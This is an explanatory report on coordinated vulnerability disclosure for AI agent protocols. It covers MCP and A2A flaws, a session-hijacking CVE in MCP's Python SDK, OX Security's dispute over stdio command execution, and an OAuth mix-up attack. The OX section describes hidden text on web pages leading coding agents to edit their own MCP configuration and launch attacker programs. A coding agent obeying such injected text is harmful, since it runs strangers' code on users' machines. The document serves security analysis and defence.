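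KRACK, the 2017 attack on Wi-Fi, shows how disclosure can go wrong. Mathy Vanhoef notified the vendors whose products he had tested in mid-July. He then realised how many other devices had the flaw and turned to the CERT Coordination Center, which sent a broad notice to vendors on 28 August. Publication followed on 16 October. The developers of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, had objected to holding back a finished patch for so long, and Vanhoef let them release it quietly at the end of August. He later called this a mistake, because anyone who studied the patch could have worked out the attack. He said that in future OpenBSD would get notice closer to publication.

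### The argument over deadlines

Many researchers set a deadline in case the vendor does nothing. The best-known example is the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, Google's team for finding serious flaws in its own and other companies' software. Under this policy, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch, and users then have 30 days to install it before Google publishes the details.

| What the vendor does | When Google publishes the details |
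|---|---|
| Releases a patch on day 47 | Day 77 |
| Releases a patch on day 83 | Day 113 |
| Gets a grace period and releases a patch by day 104 | Day 120 |
| Misses day 90 without a grace period | Day 90 |

If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has 7 days instead of 90. Google later added the 30 days for installation so businesses could patch before opportunistic attackers had the details, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*.

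The argument for a disclosure deadline is that without one, a vendor can leave a report unread for months, while someone else may find the same flaw and sell it. Publishing the flaw at least lets users switch the product off or work around the problem. With a fixed deadline, the finder also doesn't have to negotiate each case with a company's lawyers.

A drawback of the 90-day deadline is that it is the same for a company with a security department and for two volunteers with day jobs. If the maintainers haven't released a patch by then, publication shows attackers how to exploit the flaw before users can install a fix. A patch rushed to meet the deadline may also break something else or fix only part of the flaw. A grace period helps only if the vendor is close to finishing.

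Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced the affected vendor, the product and the deadline's expiry date about a week after each report. Willis (2025), who leads the team, introduced this trial partly because of what he calls the upstream patch gap. CyberScoop describes this as the time between when a supplier releases a fix for a component and when the fix reaches products that contain it. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) is ambivalent about the trial. An early notice puts pressure on the vendor and lets downstream developers plan, but it also directs attackers to a product with an unpatched flaw.

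The patch gap is wide for agent protocols. More than 10,000 packages in Python's public index depend on MCP's Python SDK, according to Model Context Protocol's *Releases*. A fix in the SDK protects a package's users only after the developer or operator they rely on installs it.

### A report under MCP's policy

Until February 2026, researchers could report flaws in MCP through Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme on HackerOne. As of 19 February, the programme no longer covered MCP's repositories, according to Belt's *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass*. Reports now go to the maintainers of the affected repository. The change fits the protocol's move to the Linux Foundation, since one company no longer receives the reports on a standard its competitors also use.

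Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Security Policy*, someone who finds a vulnerability opens a private security advisory on GitHub for the affected SDK or the specification. Only the reporter and the maintainers can read it. Under the Python SDK's instructions, the report should include a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, its likely impact and any suggested fix. The reporter must not report the flaw in a public issue, discussion or pull request. The MCP Security Interest Group will help reporters who cannot find the right maintainer.

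The maintainers who receive the report then check whether the other official SDKs have the same flaw, which is common because the SDKs copy designs from each other and implement the same specification. The maintainers of the affected SDKs work out how badly each is affected so that they can publish their fixes and advisories together. If one advisory came out first, attackers could use it to find the flaw in SDKs that had no patch. GitHub, which has authority to issue CVE numbers, assigns one to the flaw.

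If the vulnerability comes from the specification, the SDK maintainers discuss it with the specification's maintainers. The policy does not describe what happens next, such as who decides whether to change a rule, or whether the SDK maintainers should publish before the new text is ready. It also sets no time limit for a reply, a fix or publication, so a finder who wants a deadline has to set one herself.

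The policy covers flaws in the specification and official SDKs, including injection, session hijacking, leaked tokens and access to another customer's data. It excludes attacks between a client and a local server that only crash or block the other side. This exclusion is part of a longer dispute about what MCP's local transport should protect against. A separate notice from Model Context Protocol excludes the project's reference servers because they are teaching examples. These include the servers that forwarded hostile web pages in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. Developers who copy the examples can copy their weaknesses too, but a researcher who finds a weakness in one cannot report it privately unless an SDK has the same flaw.

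Belt's experience under the old arrangement shows that triage can leave users exposed when a report is closed as a duplicate and the original issue remains open. He wrote six articles about suspected flaws in MCP and Anthropic's Claude Code, and reported five of them. Anthropic closed two reports as duplicates and two as "informative", a label for findings that the recipient does not treat as vulnerabilities. One duplicate described an OAuth attack that could steal a user's login credentials. Anthropic confirmed that the attack was viable, but a public GitHub issue already covered the underlying weakness. There was no embargo and no patch, so Belt published the details. The older line of the Python SDK did not reject the mismatched server identities behind the attack until September 2026.

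### CVE-2026-52869

A flaw in MCP's Python SDK went through the whole process of reporting and disclosure in the summer of 2026. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), a copy of the advisory, the SDK looked up a session by its identifier alone and did not check whether the caller had opened it. The July version of MCP later removed sessions.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have accounts on a company's MCP server. Alice opens a session, and Bob finds its identifier in a log file. He sends a request with his own valid access token and Alice's session identifier. The SDK accepts the token, looks up the session and processes the message as part of Alice's conversation. Under Streamable HTTP, Bob also receives the result. Under SSE, the older remote transport, the result goes to Alice, so Bob can insert messages but can't read the result.

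SSE had contained the flaw since the SDK's first release, and Streamable HTTP since version 1.8.0. Local servers and servers without sessions did not have it. The advisory also leaves out servers without authentication, because they did not separate clients from one another. Belt had described a related attack on servers without authentication in *MCP phantom task injection*, in which an attacker uses a stolen session identifier to make a trusted server ask the user for credentials.

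The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) rates the flaw 7.1 out of 10, which counts as high. The score comes from CVSS, a standard formula that adds a value for impact to a value for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.78) = 5.45

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.62

The sum is 7.07, which CVSS rounds up to 7.1. In the first line, the three numbers in brackets stand for a serious loss of secrecy, a serious loss of integrity and a slight loss of availability. In the second, the factors after 8.22 mean that the attacker can work over a network (0.85), must overcome an obstacle (0.44), needs an ordinary account (0.62) and needs no action from the victim (0.85). The obstacle is the session identifier, which is random and too long to guess. If attackers could obtain identifiers easily, the 0.44 would become 0.77 and the score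 would be 8.3. An operator whose logs are open to many employees should probably treat the score as closer to 8.3.

Version 1.27.2 fixes the flaw by recording who opened each session. If anyone else uses the session's identifier, the server replies exactly as it would to an identifier that doesn't exist, so Bob cannot confirm that he has found a real session. If many users reach a server through one shared OAuth client, such as a hosted chat service, the server must also record which user each token belongs to. Otherwise, the upgrade keeps different services out of each other's sessions but doesn't stop users of the same service from using each other's.

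| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 June | GitHub reserves the CVE number |
| 26 June | The maintainers release version 1.28.1, so the fix in 1.27.2 is already public |
| 27 June | Positive Technologies, a security company, describes the flaw under its CVE number |
| 15 July | The official CVE record appears |
| 16 July | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, records no known exploitation |
| 23 July | The Python community's advisory database publishes its entry |
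| 28 July | MCP releases the specification without sessions |

The record does not include the date of the original report, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the repair took. Releasebot's *MCP Python SDK Updates & Release Notes* dates version 1.28.1 to 26 June, so the fix was public at least 19 days before the official record. The release notes for 1.27.2 also described the change in one line, "Bind transport sessions to the authenticated principal". An attacker could have inferred the flaw from that line, but nothing in the list showed operators that it was urgent. Tools that warn about known vulnerabilities mostly rely on published records.

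A short delay in publishing details can protect people who update routinely, because the details are less visible while they do so. In this case, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53225* (2026) removed much of that protection by listing the flaw, the attack and the fixed version 18 days before the official record appeared. It gave no severity rating.

Other SDKs have also failed to keep clients apart. Versions of the Ruby SDK before 0.9.2 allowed session hijacking, according to Vulners' *PT-2026-28576*. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) reported in February that one client of the TypeScript SDK could receive another's data if a developer reused a server object for both. The TypeScript flaw had a different cause from the Python one, so a search for the Python mistake would not have found it. The Ruby flaw is more like the Python one, and MCP's policy requires a comparison between SDKs in such cases.

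### Why specification flaws fit badly

Unlike the session flaw, a specification flaw may have no clear owner, list of affected versions or patch. Even after A2A's steering committee corrects a rule, a server that never adopts the change still complies with the version it was built for.

Notifying vendors privately is also impractical when a flaw affects every compliant product. Many organisations support A2A, and anyone can run an MCP server without telling the project. A flaw disclosed to all of them would not stay secret. The finder can warn the large vendors first, but the small ones then learn of the flaw at the same time as attackers.

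In its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) similarly warns against treating problems such as misplaced trust between agents as isolated faults to patch at one endpoint. It recommends changes at every stage, from the protocol's design to the monitoring of systems in use.

A 90-day disclosure deadline can expire before MCP's next regular release. If a researcher reports a specification flaw on 1 April 2027, just after the March release, the deadline expires on 30 June, but the next regular release isn't due until 28 September, 90 days later. SDK maintainers could add a protective check in the meantime, provided it didn't break compliant software.

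Flaws in an open protocol are also harder to keep secret, because the specification is public. Marsh Ray, a researcher at the security company PhoneFactor, discovered the TLS renegotiation attack in August 2009, and a group of vendors began preparing a fix in private. On 4 November, Martin Rex, an engineer outside the group, described the same problem on the open TLS mailing list. The IETF published the fix in February 2010.

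A flaw found in MCP in July 2026 took even less analysis to spot. The protocol's Tasks extension lets a server keep working on a long task and give the client an identifier for collecting the result. The accepted proposal for the extension listed four security points. According to *Zero Auth != Zero Trust*, by the AI security company Mindgard, the published extension repeats three of them word for word and omits the one that required servers to check who is asking for a task. A compliant server can therefore let anyone who holds the identifier read the result or cancel the work. Mindgard found the omission on 27 July and reported it. Anyone who compared the two public documents could have found it too, so keeping the report private would have protected users only until someone else did.

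Even restoring that rule wouldn't protect every server. The Model Context Protocol proposal acknowledges that a server often cannot tie a task to a particular user, so the identifier is the only defence. The practical advice for those servers is to make identifiers impossible to guess and keep them out of logs, which operators can do as soon as they hear of the flaw.

The procedure for changing MCP is another obstacle. SDK maintainers can prepare a patch in a private copy of the code, but a substantial change to the specification needs a public proposal. Maintainers who follow the procedure therefore disclose the flaw when they propose the fix.

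### What A2ABreak's researchers disclosed

Lotfi and colleagues found eleven flaws in A2A's specification. They reported the two they considered most severe to the maintainers, along with proposed repairs: contexts that have no owner, and identity that is lost along a chain of agents. The paper on A2ABreak then lists all eleven flaws and the section of the specification where each arises. The researchers also released their code, prompts, protocol map, attack traces and formal models.

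Publishing these flaws departs from the usual practice of waiting for a fix. Eight of the eleven had no verified repair, and nine were not part of the private report the paper describes. An attacker can now read the list and look for agents that hold long negotiations in shared contexts or leave tasks paused indefinitely.

An embargo on the context flaw would have achieved little, since A2A's maintainers had already discussed context ownership on GitHub in March. Publication lets agent developers add an ownership check without waiting for the committee to settle the wording. It also lets other researchers examine the evidence, which matters because the system produced some false alarms.

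Releasing the map makes the next search cheaper for everyone. In a full run, extracting rules and building the map cost about $35, while one round of searching for flaws and checking them cost only $6.30. A maintainer could use the map to test a proposed repair, but it could also help an attacker look for a twelfth flaw. The researchers could have published the map and withheld the attack traces for a few months, though a capable language model might have reconstructed the traces from the descriptions.

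### The cryptographic weaknesses that stayed secret

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

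A weakness in the underlying mathematics is like a specification flaw in that no single vendor is responsible for it and no ordinary patch can fix it. The remedy is moving to the newer post-quantum standards, which the companies' findings do not affect. Both companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Britain's national timetable runs to 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for the rest, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. A 90-day disclosure deadline would expire years before most organisations had finished moving. A usable attack could also expose old messages, because spies and criminals can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later.

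Because of the secrecy, outside researchers couldn't check the findings or tell operators which systems to replace first. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* describes how two US government statements on 2 December caused confusion. In one, three agencies, including the NSA, said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in the other the NSA called the threat significant. People with private briefings then disclosed some details. A British official confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in use. Gongora's *Digital security* reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. That is sensible planning advice, but it doesn't establish which algorithms the companies had weakened.

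Government involvement also raises a conflict of interest that ordinary disclosure between a researcher and a vendor does not, because an intelligence agency that protects its own country's networks also has an interest in reading other people's messages. Cryptographers have reason to worry about this because of Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator suspected of containing an NSA backdoor. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptographic research. The companies argued in a statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

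Anthropic has been far more open about attacks that nobody can yet use. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the cipher AES. Neither threatened a system in use. In late November the company published papers on a theoretical quantum attack against two post-quantum standards. An outside group of cryptographers judged that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

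The difference in disclosure between A2ABreak and the December statement is easier to justify by what defenders can do with the details. A developer who learns about contexts without owners can add a check the same week. An operator who learned exactly how to attack an encryption algorithm would still face a long migration, and attackers would have the method throughout. Whether to name the algorithm is a harder question, because the name would help operators decide what to replace first but would also show rival researchers where to look.

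### AI-found bugs and faster attacks

Coordinated disclosure depends on maintainers having time to read the reports. Language models make reports easier to write but not always easier to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that some attacks are easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. For subtler results, even a computer-checked proof may need an expert to confirm that the theorem expresses the right claim.

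Reports about agent protocols also differ in how easy they are to check. A report that Bob can use Alice's session identifier is easy to test on a server. Checking a claim that A2A's specification lacks a rule is harder, because someone has to confirm that no other passage supplies it. If 50 people ran a tool like A2ABreak and each submitted the same 16 candidates, the maintainers would have 800 reports. At 15 minutes each, checking them all would take 200 hours, although the maintainers would soon learn to recognise the duplicates.

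Open-source maintainers already have to sort real vulnerability reports from worthless AI-generated ones. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool curl, estimated in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports were worthless AI-generated text and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. The project ended its cash rewards in January 2026. But curl's developers also fixed dozens of genuine bugs that a researcher had found with AI tools in the autumn of 2025, so rejecting every AI-assisted report would have left real faults in the code.

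MCP's Python SDK has also tightened its rules for public contributions. Release notes collected by Releasebot show an AI-assisted contribution policy in June 2026. By August the project required outside pull requests to link to an issue assigned to the contributor, and by September it asked people to disclose the use of AI in comments as well. These rules do not apply to private vulnerability reports, and the notes give no reasons for them. The rules suggest that maintainers' attention is limited, and the same people may have to triage security advisories.

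Faster attacks leave less time to install a patch after it is released. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter is a forecast by companies that know the technology well, some of which also sell defences. It does not measure how quickly attackers now turn a patch into a working attack.

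Google Project Zero has not shortened its standard 90-day deadline in response. Its public list of reports, *Reporting Transparency*, includes a flaw reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Willis also applied the reporting trial to Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities.

If AI lets several people find the same flaw within weeks, keeping it secret for 90 days protects users less than it used to, because an attacker may already have found it. That favours a shorter deadline. But a shorter deadline is safe only once AI also speeds up testing and installation, and an operator who must test an upgrade with a dozen connected systems may still need weeks.

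Maintainers can shorten the delay between a public fix and its advisory without rushing the fix or its tests. Once an SDK's patch is on GitHub, an attacker can ask a language model what vulnerability the patch fixes. For CVE-2026-52869, operators would have known why to upgrade at least 19 days sooner if the maintainers had published the advisory with version 1.27.2.

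## The dispute over command execution in MCP's local transport

Coordinated disclosure works only if maintainers agree that a report describes a vulnerability. On 15 April 2026, OX Security, a company that sells software security tools, published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, a report on a behaviour of MCP's local transport that Anthropic and several other maintainers regard as intended. OX wanted a safer default in the official SDKs. The maintainers replied that developers building applications on those SDKs had to be more careful.

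MCP's local transport, stdio, uses a configuration that specifies the program to launch and its arguments, such as Python and the server's file. The SDK launches the program, then tries to open an MCP connection. If the program is not an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but the program has already run.

The flyingpenguin blogger, who promotes his own open-source security software for agents, criticises SDKs in *Ox Security Report* for starting a program before exchanging messages with it. This order would be hard to reverse, because an SDK can't exchange messages with a program it hasn't started. Any check before launch would have to judge the program by its name and arguments. Who chooses the program and its arguments matters more. On a laptop, that is normally the user, who could run the same program anyway, but OX found products that let a stranger choose.

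### How strangers came to choose the program

OX's researchers first noticed the behaviour in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent whose users could set up their own local MCP server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, they suspected a library from LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, before they traced the launch to MCP's own SDK. They then looked for other products in which outside input could reach the configuration. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts these into four groups:

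| How outside input reached the configuration | Examples | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| A settings page let visitors define a local server | LangFlow, GPT Researcher | A limit on who may choose programs |
| A filter allowed programs that can start other programs | Flowise, Upsonic | Checks on arguments as well as names |
| Text on a web page led a coding tool to edit its own configuration | Windsurf | The user's approval |
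| The settings page offered only remote servers, but the service behind it also accepted local ones | Letta AI, DocsGPT | A refusal by the service itself |

Most of these are composition failures. Starting a local program on a user's own machine is reasonable, and so is providing a web page for changing settings, but combining the two lets someone on the internet run programs on the machine that hosts the page.

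### What OX counted and what it estimated

OX's researchers ran commands on six live services with paying customers, which is the firmest evidence of real exposure. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* also reports more than 7,000 servers on the public internet, and flyingpenguin reports 7,374, found with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. A stranger may not be able to change the configuration of all these servers. The 915 public copies of LangFlow are a better guide to exposure, because LangFlow let visitors configure a server without logging in, though some operators may have put a login in front of it.

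The figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances is an estimate. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reported that OX had extrapolated it from the public servers, so each server counted represents about 27 instances. Later versions presented this upper limit as a minimum. OX Security's summary for managers, *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, gives "200K+ exposed servers", and bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* gives more than 200,000 public servers.

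The 150 million downloads in OX's title probably include some double counting. flyingpenguin lists 73 million for MCP's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM (a gateway to language models) and 22 million for the FastMCP library, for a total of 152 million. FastMCP depends on the SDK, so installing it usually downloads both.

OX made more than 30 private reports. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* describes these as accepted, but OX's advisory lists 13 projects whose maintainers rejected a report, and describes the list as partial.

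Sources also differ on the number of CVEs. The Hacker News (2026) listed ten different CVEs in April. OX's table has ten rows but gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same CVE number. The advisory lists a separate CVE for Jaaz and now contains 12 CVEs, along with five findings that have none. All 12 are for products that use MCP, and none is for the SDK. In OX's table, three of the ten products have a patch, one has a new warning for its users, and six are listed only as reported.

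### When OX contacted Anthropic

Accounts differ on the date. Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026) has OX raising the issue repeatedly from November 2025. VentureBeat gives November as the start of the research and January as the first contact, and flyingpenguin, working from OX's full report, gives 7 January. Tech Newsday probably took the start of the research for the first report. OX's own pages supply the LangFlow dates and the date of publication:

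| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | OX begins its research |
| 7 January 2026 | OX contacts Anthropic |
| 11 January | OX reports its finding to LangFlow |
| About 16 January | MCP's security policy gains a warning to use stdio adapters with caution |
| 18 March | LangFlow's maintainers acknowledge the report |
| 15 April | OX publishes |

OX waited 98 days after first contacting Anthropic before publishing, slightly longer than Project Zero's standard deadline. It told Anthropic it intended to publish, and reports that Anthropic did not object.

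### Which report each reply answered

Press coverage attributes several replies to Anthropic, and at least two of them seem to answer different reports. The reply that flyingpenguin quotes clearly concerns the SDK. In it, Anthropic calls launching the command an explicit part of how stdio servers work and adds, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default".

ITPro quotes another reply, in which Anthropic rejects the finding because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". The article presents this as Anthropic's answer on the SDK, but the SDK launches programs without changing a file or asking for permission. The wording fits OX's separate finding about coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. In that attack, hidden text leads the tool to edit its MCP configuration file, though most tools ask the user first. The article's presentation is unfair to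 Anthropic because the reply makes no sense as a defence of the SDK.

The press got both quotations from OX. Anthropic had not issued its own statement by 1 May and did not respond to VentureBeat's request for comment.

Other maintainers' replies also addressed different points. LangChain's and FastMCP's maintainers, whose libraries pass the command along, said either that launching a program is the transport's purpose or that application developers must check their inputs. The maintainers of Cursor, a coding tool, said that the user has to accept the edit. Google called the behaviour in its Gemini CLI a known issue with no fix planned soon, which is closer to admitting a weakness than to defending a design.

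The defence that users give permission depends on what they are shown. OX found that a user could approve an edit without knowing what it contained. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes a related problem in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. Each of these command-line coding tools starts the MCP servers that a project defines as soon as the user agrees to trust the project's folder. "Yes" is the default answer, and Claude Code's prompt doesn't mention MCP. A developer who only wanted to read downloaded code could start an attacker's program by pressing Enter. OX credits GitHub Copilot with an explicit warning about configuration changes, so better prompts are possible.

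### The argument for changing the SDKs

OX's main argument is that a repair would do the most good in the SDKs, because every application that uses stdio relies on an SDK or a library built on one. If the SDKs blocked dangerous launches by default, each application would gain the protection when it upgraded. Otherwise, thousands of teams, many without a security specialist, have to find and deal with the danger separately.

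The record supports this. OX's advisory lists its own findings and five CVEs that other researchers obtained for the same kind of mistake in 2025 and 2026. One was in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own tool for testing servers, so even people close to the protocol made this mistake. The developers of Flowise and Upsonic knew about the danger and wrote filters, but OX got past both. Carter Rees, a technology executive whom VentureBeat interviewed, argues that a failure that recurs across so many independent products is no longer a developer's mistake.

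OX didn't publish a matching count of products that handle the configuration safely, so its findings can't show how often developers make the mistake. But the repeated failures show that a general instruction to sanitise inputs is not enough. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, expects AI-written code to make the problem worse. He told bdtechtalks that if the AI doesn't question the code underneath, the developer won't either.

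### The argument for leaving the launch alone

The maintainers' position is that stdio exists to start a program the user or developer has chosen and recorded in a configuration file. They hold that anyone allowed to write to that file already has authority to run programs on the machine. VentureBeat, which sets out this case more fully than Anthropic has in public, adds that a protocol would not be universal if it dictated which programs could be servers.

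Ordinary programming languages work the same way. Python has a function that starts other programs, and if a website passes a visitor's text to it, people blame the website. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, similarly says that OX's findings look more like an application's failure to validate input than a bug in the protocol (Muncaster, 2026, in *AI Autopsy*).

Curran still takes the findings seriously. Stdio is the usual starting point for nearly every major agent development tool, and public package indexes distribute MCP servers with few checks on their origin. He also expects unsafe configurations to last for years if they have to be fixed in thousands of separate places. Elsewhere, VentureBeat quotes him as saying the research is evidence of "a shocking gap" in AI infrastructure. His two comments are compatible, because a mistake can lie in the applications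 and still be common enough to justify changing the SDK.

In a comment on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, a reader who builds agent software objected that restricting the launch command would only move the problem. An attacker who supplies both the command and the server could use an approved command and put the harmful code in the server. The objection is right about a malicious server that the user installs. It is weaker when the attacker is a stranger filling in a web form, who must also get a harmful server onto the machine, though some approved programs can download one.

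### What each remedy would stop or break

According to CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026), OX wants the SDKs to block command shells, download tools and other risky programs by default. OX calls this an allowlist, but a list of forbidden programs is a blocklist. Both kinds of list have trouble with programs such as Python, which can do almost anything the forbidden ones can. Blocking Python would break the many legitimate servers written in it, including the one in OX's own example of correct use, but allowing it would leave a large gap. OX's success against Flowise and Upsonic is therefore evidence against this proposal.

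Another option is manifest-only execution, in which the application's developer fixes a list of servers and users can only pick from it by name. This would have stopped most of the attacks through settings pages, because a visitor could start only servers the developer had approved. It would also stop users from connecting their own tools, which is a main purpose of some of these products, such as LangFlow. In a coding tool, the configuration file is already the list, so the tool would also have to keep its agent from editing that file.

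OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains: Technical Deep Dive* also proposes requiring developers to pass a setting whose name makes clear that it allows unsafe command execution. React, a widely used library for building web pages, has long taken a similar approach. The name of its feature for inserting raw HTML begins with "dangerously".

An SDK receives the command as plain text, with no indication of whether a developer or a visitor wrote it, so it would have to require the switch for every command not on a fixed list. Many harmless applications would then stop working after an upgrade until someone added a line of code, and some developers would add it without thinking. LangFlow would have had to turn the switch on to offer local servers.

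The switch would probably have helped Letta AI and DocsGPT, though. Their settings pages offered only remote servers, so their developers had little reason to turn local ones on for the hosted service. The switch would also give reviewers a distinctive word to search for in a large codebase. It has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks among OX's proposals for the launch itself, but it would not instantly protect every downstream product, although OX claims a single change could.

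A sandbox limits what a program can do after it starts, no matter who chose the program. SecurityWeek lists protocol-level sandboxing among OX's recommendations, and Bustan suggests letting each server contact only the remote service it needs, with similar limits on files. A server that edits the user's documents still needs access to them, and operating systems isolate programs in different ways, so one rule for every SDK would be hard to write. Some maintainers rejected OX's reports because their products already ran commands in a sandbox. OX replied that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic. That is a real harm, but a much smaller one than losing customers' data.

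Operators can act before any of this happens. A hosted service that needs only remote servers can reject local ones in its backend, as well as leave them off the settings page. A product that needs local servers can run them under an account with few permissions.

### "Not a sandbox"

The trust boundary in Model Context Protocol's security policy reflects the maintainers' view that a client and the local server it starts over the stdio transport may have the same permissions on the machine. A malicious server can already run arbitrary code because someone started it, and a malicious client already controls the process it launched, so the SDK protects neither from the other. The policy states that stdio "is not a sandbox", and anyone who runs a local server with reduced permissions has to enforce the limit by other means.

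A hostile local server with the user's permissions may be able to open the files where the host keeps its chat history and the other servers' settings. This weakens MCP's design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

The policy treats an SDK crash as an ordinary bug, which researchers can report in public, if only the other end of a stdio connection can send the message that causes it. If a remote transport can also reach the faulty code, the crash remains in scope as a vulnerability. Flaws that let a program escape from a sandbox also remain in scope, even if they involve stdio.

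The full policy also lists intended behaviours that the maintainers don't accept as vulnerabilities. Attacks between the two ends of a stdio connection are among the most common. But the reasoning about equal permissions applies only to the client and the server. OX's attacker starts as neither and influences the configuration through a web form or a hidden instruction, so the maintainers have to rely on their other argument, that the application decides who may write the configuration.

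The list saves both sides time. NCC Group, a security consultancy that studied coding agents, found it hard to tell beforehand which attacks vendors would consider "by design" and which would cross a real security boundary. But a maintainer could also use such a list to dismiss an awkward report. MCP's warning about stdio adapters appeared nine days after OX first made contact, so a reader might reasonably ask whether it recorded an old decision or a new one.

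### When documented behaviour is a flaw

Documenting a default tells developers what to expect but doesn't make it a good default. MCP's maintainers kept a useful feature and made applications responsible for its risks, as the IETF did with early data in TLS 1.3. But preventing replays would have defeated the purpose of early data, whereas an explicit switch would still let developers use stdio to start any program they wanted, though it would break some upgrades. The maintainers' case would be stronger if they explained why the switch isn't worth the broken upgrades.

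On the evidence so far, launching the configured program is not a vulnerability in the SDK, but the default is still worth changing. A vulnerability report is a poor way to ask for that, because the maintainers can respond by saying only whether the behaviour is intended. A public proposal would make them discuss the drawbacks of the change. It could start with the Security Interest Group, whose Model Context Protocol page lists the isolation of stdio processes as a subject the group shares with the Transports Working Group.

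The people who judged OX's report had an interest in the outcome. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic still maintained the reference SDKs after giving MCP to the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, which would have to adapt to a new default. OX has an interest too, because it added a check for unsafe stdio configurations to its product after the research.

The CVE system can't settle the dispute over command execution. GitHub assigns CVE numbers for MCP as part of the maintainers' own advisories, so a report the maintainers reject doesn't get a number that way. The CVE Program can consider a dispute over a number, but it can't order anyone to change an SDK.

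The project could handle rejected security reports the way it handles disputes in working groups, which should go to a maintainer who doesn't share an employer with the people involved. Maintainers from other companies would then decide whether a behaviour belongs on the list of intended behaviours and publish their reasons and the date.

As of 1 May 2026, VentureBeat could find only one change on MCP's side, the caution in the security policy. The July specification still has the client launch a local server as a subprocess. More of the changes came from individual products. LiteLLM, for instance, fixed its flaw in version 1.83.7, but a developer who writes a new application on the same transport still has to decide who may choose the program that the client launches.

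## A known OAuth attack and its repair in MCP

The mix-up attack targets OAuth, the login standard that MCP uses for remote servers. Nobody disputed this attack, although researchers and maintainers disagreed about whether MCP's way of launching local programs was a vulnerability. Researchers published the attack in 2016, the IETF standardised a remedy in 2022, and MCP adopted it in July 2026. MCP's official Python SDK could still send login credentials to an attacker until September.

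### A login with OAuth

OAuth lets a user authorise one program to act for her at another service without giving the program her password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) defines three roles. The MCP client requests access, the MCP server holds the data, and an authorization server logs the user in and issues access tokens. An access token is a string the client attaches to each request as proof of permission. The authorization server may belong to a different company from the MCP server.

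Suppose Alice wants her AI assistant to read her payslips through a payroll company's MCP server:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and points the client to a document that names its authorization server.
2. The client downloads the authorization server's metadata. This file gives the server's issuer, which is the web address that identifies it, and two working addresses: an authorization endpoint, where users log in, and a token endpoint, where clients collect tokens.
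3. The client opens Alice's browser at the authorization endpoint, where she logs in and approves the request.
4. The authorization server sends her browser back to the client's return address with a short-lived code.
5. The client sends the code to the token endpoint and receives an access token.
6. The client repeats its original request with the token attached.

The code passes through the browser, where an attacker might copy it, so MCP also requires a safeguard called PKCE. The client generates a secret, includes a hash of it in step 3, and sends the secret itself in step 5. Someone who has stolen only the code can't exchange it for a token. But PKCE doesn't help if the client sends both the code and the secret to the attacker.

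### One honest server and one hostile one

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) defines a mix-up attack as one in which an attacker who controls one of a client's authorization servers tries to obtain a code or token issued by another server.

Alice now connects her assistant to a weather service that an attacker runs. Like many clients, her assistant uses the same return address for every login.

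1. The weather service names the attacker's authorization server. The client records that this login is with the attacker's server and opens Alice's browser there.
2. The attacker's server immediately redirects her browser to the payroll company's authorization server. The redirected request contains the client's genuine ID and return address, along with the PKCE hash from the client's own request.
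3. Alice sees the real payroll login page and approves.
4. The payroll company's authorization server sends a code to the client's return address.
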